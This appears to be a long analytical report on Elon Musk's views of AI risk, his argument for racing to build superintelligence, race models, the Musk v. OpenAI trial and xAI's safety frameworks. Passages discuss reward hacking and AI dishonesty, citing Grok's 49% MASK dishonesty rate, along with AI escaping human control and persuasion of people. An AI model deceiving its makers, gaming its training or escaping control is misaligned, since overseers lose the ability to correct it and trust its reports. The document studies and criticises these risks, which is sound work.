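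Musk consistently expects things too soon, as he has with Tesla's products, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him calling himself "pathologically optimistic". Someone who ignored him in 2020 because they were sure superintelligence was a century away would now look more wrong than he does. Even so, his dates are a poor guide to when to have precautions ready.

Musk's predicted date for AI to exceed all of humanity combined has moved later about as fast as time has passed. In March 2024 he put it in 2029, five years off. In Riyadh in October 2024, he gave AI one or two years to match a person and "probably three years from that point" to match everyone, which again gives late 2028 to late 2029. In July 2026 he said roughly five years, or 2031, according to the English summary SmokingJoe (2026) posted in *Elon Musk on AI*. The date had moved by about two years in the 21 months since Riyadh.

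In 赵's account of that interview, Musk predicts that AI will overtake human intelligence in five years, with no mention of humanity's combined intelligence. That version would make the slip look much worse. The English summary is more likely right, since Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report, also has him speaking of humanity's total intelligence. The difference matters because Musk could consistently believe that AI will soon surpass any one person but will take until 2031 to surpass all eight billion people combined.

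### What should be done

Musk's proposals have changed more than the rest of his warnings. In 2014 he was already investing in AI companies, though ITPro reported him as saying that he did so to keep an eye on what they were developing, not for the return. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, to fund AI safety research.

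By 2017 Musk's main demand was for a regulator. He told the governors that AI was a rare case in which the state should regulate before harm occurred, because reacting afterwards would be too late. The regulator would first learn what developers were doing and make rules only once it understood their work. In Austin the next year, he again called for a public body that would gain insight into the companies and then oversee them. He said AI was more dangerous than nuclear warheads, which nobody would let just anyone build, and called the lack of oversight insane.

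In September 2018, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI, but that his efforts had been futile.

Musk made his most drastic demand in March 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. The signatories also called for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI.

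No laboratory paused. Musk said at the time that the leading developers would ignore the letter but that at least someone had given the warning. The letter is therefore better evidence of what he was willing to endorse than of what he expected. He had incorporated xAI earlier the same month, which led some critics to suspect that he wanted time to catch up. The suspicion is reasonable, but a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have helped any company that was behind, and many of the signatories had no company.

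Musk kept asking for oversight after he had his own frontier AI developer. In September 2023, after a closed meeting of technology executives and US senators, he said that AI needed a referee. He used the same word two months later at the British government's AI Safety Summit, where he described an independent body that could watch the leading companies and raise the alarm. This was less than he had wanted in 2018, because such a body could warn about the companies' work but not stop it.

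In August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused great harm. Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it at the end of September.

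Musk's support for the bill is the best evidence that his demand for regulation was sincere, because the bill would have applied to his own company's largest models as well as its rivals'. He has not publicly endorsed a specific law of that kind since.

Musk did not sign either of two public statements on the risks of AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

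Musk didn't sign the 2023 statement, but that is weak evidence of his view of the danger, since he had said the same thing in stronger words for years. The 2025 call went further and would have forbidden what his company had been founded to build. Anyone who thinks AI can't be stopped has another reason not to sign. But in March 2023 he had signed a call for a pause that he didn't expect anyone to observe. By 2025 he was no longer willing, or at least no longer moved, to make such a gesture.

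In the *Economist* interview he proposed that competing laboratories, rather than a regulator, examine each other's frontier models for a week or two before release. Their executives would also meet to discuss safety, perhaps every week or every other week. He had discussed the idea at length with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He argued that government officials lack the technical background to judge whether a frontier model is fit for release, whereas competitors have the knowledge and a commercial reason to look for faults.

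The argument about expertise has some merit. Few people outside the laboratories can evaluate a frontier model quickly, and a rival would be glad to find a fault. But rivals also depend on each other's goodwill, because each will soon have its own model under review. A company might overlook a fault in the hope of the same treatment, or invent one to delay a competitor. The plan, as reported, also does not oblige a company to hold back a model that fails.

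In 2017, when officials knew even less about AI, Musk wanted a regulator set up early so that it could learn. In 2026 he took officials' ignorance as a reason to leave the work to the companies. According to SmokingJoe's summary, the reviews would show when the government really needed to step in. The government would therefore wait for a warning from the industry, although Musk had once wanted it to act before any harm was done.

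Musk still backs one remedy that requires no government action. In April 2026 he told the court that Neuralink's aim was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis", in which implants connect people's brains to AI. The idea is that if people and machines think together, people are less likely to become to AI what chimpanzees are to humans. Neuralink's trials so far involve patients with unmet medical needs. To achieve that aim, the company would have to go far beyond those trials before superintelligence arrived.

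### Since the renaming

Musk did not mention danger in his 4 October posts about the new name, which Pearl (2026) reproduced in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*.

On 5 October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had returned to his 2014 image of humanity as a boot loader. He now suggested that humanity might count it as a success to have started up a superintelligence that spread beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety. In 2014 he had hoped that people were not the boot loader, and said that they "unfortunately" probably were. His prediction is the same in both years, but he now seems to mind it much less.

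Two weeks later he wrote on X that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" people, and added, "I might be one of them." EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) notes that he didn't define "one-shot." The term comes from video games, where it means to defeat an opponent with a single blow, so he presumably meant that a machine might win somebody over completely in one conversation. His 2017 warning about forged news also concerned persuasion, but he had not previously counted himself among the likely victims.

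Isaacson recorded the *Builders* interview on 6 August, two months before the renaming, so it is not evidence of what Musk thought about the danger after he adopted the new word. The interview came out on 20 October, and Chinese sites were still reporting it in December as a startling prophecy.

Musk made his boldest statement of the autumn on 22 November, in a reply on X to Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who makes programmes about technology and risk. He wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The singularity is a supposed point after which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict what will follow. *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum post (srmanuel, 2026), and *Elon Musk*, a blog post (Mark, 2026), give the same wording of his reply.

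The government's definition of Super Intelligence does not fit this post, because AI that meets it has existed for decades and nobody would announce it as unequivocal. Musk must have meant something much more capable, though perhaps not as capable as Bostrom's definition requires. He may also have been exaggerating. According to srmanuel, Musk welcomed readers to the singularity over a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software. That would be a fine achievement, but hardly a singularity in the sense of a point beyond which nobody can foresee the future.

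Taken literally, the post would mean that what Musk had warned about since 2014 now existed, and he welcomed it without calling for precautions. The post does not necessarily contradict his July forecast, which was about the combined intelligence of all humanity.

He sounded more careful nine days later, on 1 December, when the American magazine *Tablet* asked him where humanity stood in the cycle of civilisation. He said that it was at its peak, at least technologically, and still rising fast. 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) gives, in Chinese, his list of what might end the rise: a great natural disaster, a world war, or a superintelligence that got out of control and killed all or nearly all of humanity. He said the chance of the last was not zero.

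Musk's newer phrase, "not zero", doesn't show that he has lowered his estimate of 10% to 20%, because he used both in Riyadh, one straight after the other. He also still treats superintelligence as worse than nuclear weapons. He told *Tablet* that a global thermonuclear war would set humanity back for a while, whereas he said superintelligence might leave no one, or almost no one, alive.

In the same interview he refused to regard people as merely a boot loader. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026) explains that he based this on engineering rather than sentiment. He argued that digital superintelligence has yet to prove reliable, while humans have long shown they can survive on Earth, so civilisation should keep them as a safety net. For the same reason, he wanted people to have more children and settle beyond the planet. He expected some people to see superintelligence as almost a god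 and worship it, a prediction that Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* (2026) also reports.

A safety net might preserve civilisation if the machines broke down, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that worked well and had the goal of eliminating people, since it could also use rockets to reach other planets. Musk's earlier proposals, the regulator and the pause, were meant to keep anyone from building such a machine carelessly.

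## Musk's argument for building what he fears

Musk defends himself with a racing argument: others will build the dangerous thing anyway, so someone who takes the danger seriously had better build it first. He has never set this out step by step, but his emails, interviews and testimony since 2015 supply four premises:

1. Superintelligence is dangerous.
2. Someone will build it whether or not Musk does.
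3. Who builds it first affects how well it turns out.
4. Musk's company would build it more safely than its rivals.

Musk concludes that his company should try to build superintelligence first. That doesn't quite follow even if all four premises are true, because another company in the race may make the others hurry. He also has to assume that the good his company does by entering outweighs the harm of speeding up the others. He seldom discusses that assumption, and a statement he made in 2026 counts against it.

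### OpenAI as an answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the message among correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI. Altman, now Musk's best-known rival, had therefore presented half of the racing argument to him seven months before they and their co-founders announced OpenAI.

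Musk wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and he told the jury in 2026 that it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". He also distrusted the people in charge. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023) reports that Musk called Larry Page "cavalier" about the technology. In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship".

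A dictatorship of that kind is a different danger from loss of control, which Musk illustrated in his 2014 speech with a demon that obeys nobody, because a dictator has to control the AI he rules with. Musk could fear both in 2015 because he wasn't yet saying that control would be impossible.

OpenAI's founders planned some safeguards that did not depend on anyone's good character. The organisation was to be a non-profit, and in November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before it released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. An email published by OpenAI shows that he wanted himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever on the board, with two outsiders to be added later.

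Musk's confidence in this arrangement did not last. Before he left in 2018, he tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his for-profit company. Fortune (2024) quotes his email saying that only Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, testified that Musk had at first seemed open to Altman as chief executive but then said that "people needed to know he was in charge". Brockman was a defendant, so his account is not neutral, but the Tesla email also shows Musk looking for safety in a company he controlled.

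In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Some of its staff then left to found Anthropic, which by July 2026 he considered the leader in AI. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that he hadn't intended this.

Musk thinks that founding OpenAI, his first attempt to make AI safer by joining the race, sped the race up. Founding it may not have been a mistake, since Google alone might have done worse and other people might have started similar companies. But he needs some reason to expect a better result from his second attempt. He concluded that every choice leads to acceleration, so one can be sad about it or "join the club".

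### xAI as an answer to OpenAI

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. Two days later, he said in an audio discussion on Twitter that it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. He had helped to found OpenAI to counter Google, and now wanted xAI to counter OpenAI. That May, he had told CNBC that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, might have more control over OpenAI than OpenAI's leaders realised.

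*Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports three reasons Musk gave in the same discussion for joining in: that AGI was inevitable, that spectators do not get to decide the outcome, and that a "unipolar" future, in which one company had a monopoly of AI, would be undesirable. These are close to the reasons for founding OpenAI, with a new company in Google's place.

Musk's account of why the new builder would be better had changed. OpenAI's founders had relied on its non-profit status and its board. For xAI, Musk relied mainly on the character of the AI, which was to be curious and seek the truth. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him on this at the trial. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit and called them all socially beneficial. Savitt asked why he hadn't started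 a non-profit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. Musk replied that he thought he had already done so with OpenAI, "but they stole it". That reply explains his grievance, but not why he decided that his next attempt could do without OpenAI's safeguards.

Musk also had a less noble motive, which was regret at missing out on OpenAI's commercial success. In the CNBC interview, he admitted he had been "a huge idiot" for leaving before it took off. He could also have feared what the company would do, and nothing he said in 2023 separates that fear from the regret.

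### Whether anyone can stop it

Optimists such as Marc Andreessen deny that superintelligence is dangerous. If they are right, Musk loses his safety reason for building it and keeps only the commercial one. He can reply that catastrophe doesn't have to be likely, and that his own estimate of a 10% to 20% chance would be enough to support the safety reason. But a risk that large is also a reason for nobody to build superintelligence, so his argument for racing depends heavily on his claim that stopping everyone is impossible.

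*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers some support for Musk's argument. In its model of a race to AGI, the players deploy early however large the possible catastrophe is, although economists usually expect a firm to delay an irreversible investment that might go badly wrong. The catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who caused it, so a player who holds back gives up the prize and is still exposed to the others' recklessness.

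Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that rivals can escape a dangerous race if they can watch each other. In their model, two firms advance a technology until each chooses to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so a firm that stops keeps earning from what it already has. While the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each firm carries on whatever the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, but only if the other does too.

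If both firms are known to be rational and each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, once it is racing alone, will also prefer to stop. But if the firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria (outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its plan) where both race until disaster. And if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be the sort that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

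Whether someone will build superintelligence anyway depends partly on what the leading companies believe about each other, and Musk runs one of them. Fudenberg and Koh quote two of his rivals speaking at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

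Musk told The Economist that he sometimes thought "we probably shouldn't press" a stop button even if there were one, because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. He hedged the remark with "perhaps", but it would give a competitor some reason to doubt that SpaceX would join a pause. It also changes his argument. If he would leave the button alone, he is building superintelligence partly because he thinks it is worth the risk, and not only because he can't prevent it.

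*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to supporters of racing. They treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The paper argues that racing reduces safety, may bring smaller rewards than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the claim that others will build superintelligence anyway becomes more likely to be true as more people act on it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

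Musk's best argument is competition from China. He told The Economist that Chinese developers do so well with relatively few chips that they would have a good chance of leading if they had more. He pointed out that the American government can forbid its own companies to use Chinese models but has no authority over the rest of the world. A pause by American companies alone might therefore only change who leads.

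That is a serious difficulty for any pause, but it doesn't prove that a pause is impossible. Musk wanted Chinese companies included in his proposed mutual reviews, and he accepted that either government could limit the release of a dangerous model. Blocking a release is much easier than halting research, since the company may keep developing the model in private. But if he thinks Washington and Beijing could block releases, he has less reason to be sure that they could never agree to halt research.

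### Whether it matters who is first

Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to testify as an expert on the dangers of AI. He said that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage", and that its lead would keep growing. A system that could do AI research might improve itself too quickly for rivals to catch up, and its makers' choices would then matter enormously. Russell also said that the winner-take-all struggle, which includes Musk's own company, was itself a threat to humanity.

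If several companies built superintelligence within months of each other and none gained a large lead, it would matter less which was first. Musk said in July 2026 that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was getting quite close to Anthropic's Fable, which he considered the smartest model available. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress became fast enough at the end, but nobody knows whether it will.

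This uncertainty is awkward for Musk because he has used two versions of the racing argument. In one, his company has to win. In the other, it only has to be strong enough to keep anyone else from winning outright, which is what he meant by a counterweight to Google and by opposing a unipolar future. If the first company to build superintelligence takes everything, a SpaceX victory would create the monopoly he objected to in 2023. If it doesn't, there is less reason to be first or to hurry. The counterweight version is easier to defend, but it supports being among the leaders, whereas his reported remarks to staff in August 2026 were about being ahead of them.

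### Truth-seeking AI

"If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," Musk testified, according to TechRadar's *'The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation'*. His fuller argument depends on the kind of mind he wants Grok to have. When he introduced xAI, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find a world with humanity much more interesting than one without it.

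Musk explained his reasoning in a 2026 interview with the podcasters Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He said the purpose of xAI is to understand the universe. A system with that purpose has to be curious and has to exist, he argued, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. It will also want to know where humanity is going, which gives it a reason to help humanity continue and expand. Killing everyone would free enough material for only a tiny increase in robots or solar cells, and would destroy everything the system could have learned from people.

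The last step is the best part of the argument because it doesn't require the AI to be kind. If people take few resources to keep alive and are interesting to watch, even a fairly selfish superintelligence might spare them. But it could be curious about people without caring for them, just as scientists were fascinated by chimpanzees and still used them in medical experiments. Shin recalls a 1967 short story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer destroys humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

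Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting thing that an AI could make of their atoms. Musk answered that they were more interesting than rocks. But a superintelligence could make things other than humans or rocks, and Patel suggested that it might find those more interesting than people. Musk then said that many copies of the same robot would add little, whereas eliminating humanity would lose information. That is a good reply if the robots are identical, but Patel raised a harder case, in which the AI makes a million different varieties and keeps some humans on Earth. Humanity would survive in that case, but perhaps only as one of many things the AI finds interesting.

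True beliefs do not determine goals, as Musk's own example of an AI that starts a war to enrich an investor shows. Patel made the same point with Soviet and Nazi scientists, who discovered real physics while working for murderous governments. Musk replied that such people had to seek the truth for their work to succeed, and that someone stuck in a system doesn't necessarily believe in it. But in saying so he conceded Patel's point, because the correct physics was just as useful to those governments whether or not the scientists believed in them.

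Even if Grok could discover moral truths, SpaceX would still have to make it care about them. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths might defend Musk's argument by saying that if cruelty is wrong, a mind that seeks every truth should eventually discover that. But people sometimes do what they know is wrong, so discovering that cruelty is wrong would not necessarily make Grok care about avoiding it.

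Musk also tends to treat seeking the truth and telling it as the same thing, but an AI can learn the truth about physics and still lie to people about what it is doing. Honesty would make an AI safer, because one that honestly reported its plans would be much easier to correct. Patel raised the problem of reward hacking, in which a model rewarded for success during training learns to cheat and claim that it succeeded. Musk answered that reality is the best check, because a badly designed rocket blows up. That checks whether the rocket works, but not whether the AI followed its instructions or told its makers everything it had put into the design.

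When pressed on reward hacking, Musk offered a more practical idea, which is to build tools that work like a programmer's debugger and trace a mistake or attempted deception to its source inside the model, down to a single artificial neuron if necessary. This is more promising than relying on curiosity, because such tools might reveal a bad goal whatever the system's general character. But he also said Anthropic had done a good job of this, so the idea is weak evidence that his own company is the better builder.

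Musk doesn't claim that any of this is certain to work. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying, which is reasonable up to a point. He also told The Economist that AI should care about humanity and want people to be happy, which is a better goal than curiosity. But if SpaceX knew how to make Grok care about people, it could do so directly instead of relying on curiosity. If it doesn't know how, it has little reason to expect curiosity to lead to care.

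Musk's argument for entering the race works only if his company is safer than whichever company would otherwise win. In a July 2026 interview, he said he thought Anthropic was in the lead, called Amodei "a very principled person", and said that nobody he had met at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector". Good intentions don't make a company competent, and he joked that a few of the paving stones on the road to hell are well-intentioned. But Page's attitude had been a large part of his case against Google, and he had no comparable complaint about Anthropic, which he now wanted to overtake. Critics also point to Grok's failures.

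### What another competitor does to the risk

Musk's entry could make superintelligence more dangerous even if his company were the most careful in the field. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting precautions helps a team finish first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

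How much teams cut corners also depends on enmity and on how widely capability varies between teams. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When capability varies widely, skill usually decides the race, so cutting corners gains little.

Suppose that capability varies over a range as wide as the range of safety levels, and that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. With full enmity, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues puts the risk of disaster at 50% for two teams and 67% for three. With enmity of 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but a third team raises it to 33%. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts about AI. They show that a newcomer can raise the risk without being more reckless than the existing teams.

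Adding a team doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, those that know they are weak skimp most on safety. A larger field is then more likely to include a strong team that wins without skimping. With enmity of 0.5, a third team raises the risk from about 56% to 63% when capability varies over the same range as safety, but lowers it from 4.7% to 3.1% when capability varies four times as widely.

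In both cases, a company that is trying to catch up can increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones choose less safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk. If its closest rival halves the gap, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%, even if the rival never wins.

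Musk could object that every team in the model dislikes disaster equally, whereas he thought Page didn't take the danger seriously. The objection matters most for 2015. A team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting safety, so in the model a Google monopoly would have been perfectly safe, and OpenAI would have made it less so. Musk believed that Google would be careless or tyrannical even without competition. The model is also static, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. Teams choose only once, so it leaves out agreements and whether rivals could see each other stop.

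A calculation with invented numbers can include both the possible benefit of a safer builder and the harm of a faster race. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if Musk stays out. If he enters, he has a 0.2 chance of winning, and the risk is 10% if he does. In the other 0.8 of cases another company wins, but the extra competition has made it less careful, so the risk is 20% plus some number of percentage points, *d*. The total risk if he enters, in per cent, is

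0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (20 + *d*) = 18 + 0.8*d*.

That is below 20 only if *d* is less than 0.2 × (20 − 10) / 0.8, or 2.5 points.

| Added risk when another company wins (*d*) | Total risk if Musk enters | Compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 18% | 2 points lower |
| 1 point | 18.8% | 1.2 points lower |
| 2.5 points | 20% | The same |
| 5 points | 22% | 2 points higher |

In this example, Musk's safer methods halve the risk when his company wins, which is a generous assumption. A fairly small effect on its rivals still cancels the benefit, because the company wins in only one case out of five and the pressure it puts on rivals does harm in the other four.

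The limit on *d* depends heavily on the other assumptions. If his chance of winning were 0.5, he could raise the risk under other winners by up to 10 points before doing net harm. If it were 0.05, the limit would be about half a point. The limit would also be half a point if he kept the original 0.2 chance but his company lowered the risk only from 20% to 18%, as it might if the likely winner were already careful. If his company were no safer than the others, any increase would make his entry harmful.

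*d* could also be negative, because a competitor might make others safer by publishing good methods, hiring away reckless people or exposing faults. Musk's plan for laboratories to test each other's models is meant to work partly this way. But a company doesn't obviously need to build a frontier model to do most of these things, and Musk said his earlier entry had accelerated AI.

### The August 2026 remark

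Musk addressed Cursor's staff for the first time around 15 August 2026, when SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. He reportedly told them that AI models were certain to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. *The Information* based its report of the meeting on accounts from five anonymous insiders, according to Gizmodo's *Not 'Used to Losing'*.

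In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) argued that the remark "makes zero sense". He asked why it matters whether Musk builds AI first if it will inevitably escape control. He wrote that a country might build nuclear weapons to deter others from using theirs, but that Musk's reasoning is more like expecting nuclear annihilation regardless and wanting the biggest bomb. He added that Musk wasn't even coherently arguing that only his company could be trusted.

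The charge fails because a builder can affect the outcome without keeping control. Parents influence what kind of adults their children become, even though they can't control them once they're grown. A developer might likewise give a system its values while it was still weak enough to train, and those values might last after nobody could give it orders. Musk had said as much to The Economist, calling it "an exercise in vanity" to think he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself and adding that people could make sure it had good values. He told Patel that it would be foolish to assume humans could keep control. When Patel suggested that this made him a doomer, Musk answered that he was just trying to be realistic.

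So the remark is coherent, at least if Musk meant what he had said elsewhere. But this defense makes his position harder to hold in other ways. People can correct a superintelligence with bad values only if they keep control of it, so if they are going to lose control, the builder has to get the values right the first time. That is a reason to take more time, and a company in a hurry to be first has less of it. The outcome would also depend almost entirely on SpaceX's skill at giving an AI good values, and Musk's main proposal for doing that is truth-seeking.

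Musk's expectation that no one will be able to control a superintelligence also undermines one of his original reasons for racing. In 2016 he feared that Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator, but Hassabis couldn't rule through a machine that didn't obey him. Musk can still worry that someone will misuse AI before it escapes control, or that another company will give it worse values.

The remark comes from anonymous sources and is reported only in paraphrase, so Musk may have said something about values that nobody passed on. According to Gizmodo, he also told the staff that Grok had fallen behind, that it desperately needed to catch up and that he "wasn't used to losing". This suggests a simpler motive as well, since wanting to win would be reason enough to build the best AI first, even if he had never thought about human extinction.

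### The judge's remark and the end of the case

On 30 April 2026, before the jury came in, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI were arguing about how much witnesses could say about AI's dangers. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out to Musk's side that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks he warned of, Ortutay reported. She added that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands", and told both sides to keep AI's danger to humanity out of the trial.

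Her first comment doesn't refute Musk, because the racing argument is a case for building in the same field. The second is more damaging because, even if Musk sincerely believed he was the safest builder, he would be asking everyone else to accept his judgment of himself when their lives might be at stake. OpenAI's founders had at least planned a board that could refuse him. Neither comment was a legal finding, and the judge said the trial was not about AI safety.

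OpenAI's lawyers made a similar point in their closing argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. They said the court should reject Musk's claims because he had engaged in the same conduct he was criticising. They also said he had sued too late, and he lost on this ground. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had missed the deadline. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case.

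Fortune (2026) noted that the deadline was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026). The court therefore did not decide who was the more trustworthy builder of AI or whether Musk's fears were sincere.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She had already suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, and no ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December.

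## Safety practice at Musk's AI company

The racing argument holds only if SpaceX's AI unit is more careful than its rivals, and given Musk's warnings, it has strong reason to be. Delaying a product, hiring people to look for faults or publishing embarrassing test results is better evidence of what Musk believes than changing the company's name, because the company sacrifices more to do it.

### What his estimate would lead one to expect

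Musk has put the chance that AI goes badly wrong at 10% to 20%. If he means extinction, a precaution that lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save, on average, eight million of the eight billion people now alive. No company could be sure that a precaution would achieve this, but someone who took the figure seriously would pay a lot for a fair chance that it would.

When Musk backed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he endorsed safety plans, shutdown controls and outside audits. Many developers also publish their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve of them, including xAI's. One common element is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. One would also expect a worried developer to test for dangerous abilities before each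 release, let outsiders check the results, and employ safety staff who can delay or stop a release.

Precautions that hardly slow a company down, such as publishing test results or naming the person who can stop a release, are the fairer test of whether Musk's fears affect what his company does. He could defend skipping precautions that delay its models, because a company that delays may lose the race to a more reckless one, but he can't use that defence for precautions that cause little delay.

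### The company's risk framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI issued its first draft in February 2025 (xAI, 2025). The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it left out every version of Grok then in use or in training. xAI planned to update it within three months but took six, publishing its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August. The company has replaced that text twice since.

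| | December 2025 version | June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Malicious use and loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Outside tests named | Six | None |
| Numerical limits | Two | None |
| Protection against cyberattacks | Mainly the model's basic training to refuse | Tests, refusal training, filters and monitoring |
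| Condition for release | Test results weighed against other factors, including benefits | Risk must be "acceptable" |

The two numerical limits are in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December. One required an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The other required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a question asked neutrally with its answer when pressured to lie.

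A 50% limit on dishonesty is very loose for a company that advertises truth-seeking AI. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, would have met it only narrowly. Its model card (the summary of tests that a developer publishes with a model) reported a dishonesty rate of 49% with reasoning switched on. Still, because the limit is published, outsiders can see how loose it is and whether a model meets it.

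xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. Under this version, the company fully assesses each frontier model at least once a year. It may run smaller evaluations when it updates a model, after a serious incident, or when it has reason to think that the risk has changed. For each danger, it gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, estimates the probability and severity, and monitors the model after release. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety.

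xAI promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. On paper, that is a stronger promise than the December one, which allowed that benefits might outweigh a bad result on a particular test. It also doesn't depend on what competitors do. But the company doesn't define "acceptable". It mentions "risk tiers" without describing them and thresholds without giving their values, and it leaves the final decision to an overall judgment of the evidence. Nobody outside the company could show that it had broken the promise.

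If the risk is too high, xAI may, under the framework, restrict a model's full abilities to trusted users, add controls for particular kinds of customer, or repeat the assessment. During a dangerous event, it may cut off the accounts involved or temporarily shut the system down, and it may investigate afterwards what went wrong. The framework uses the word "may" for nearly all of these steps. The firmest commitment is to send incident reports to the authorities when the law requires it.

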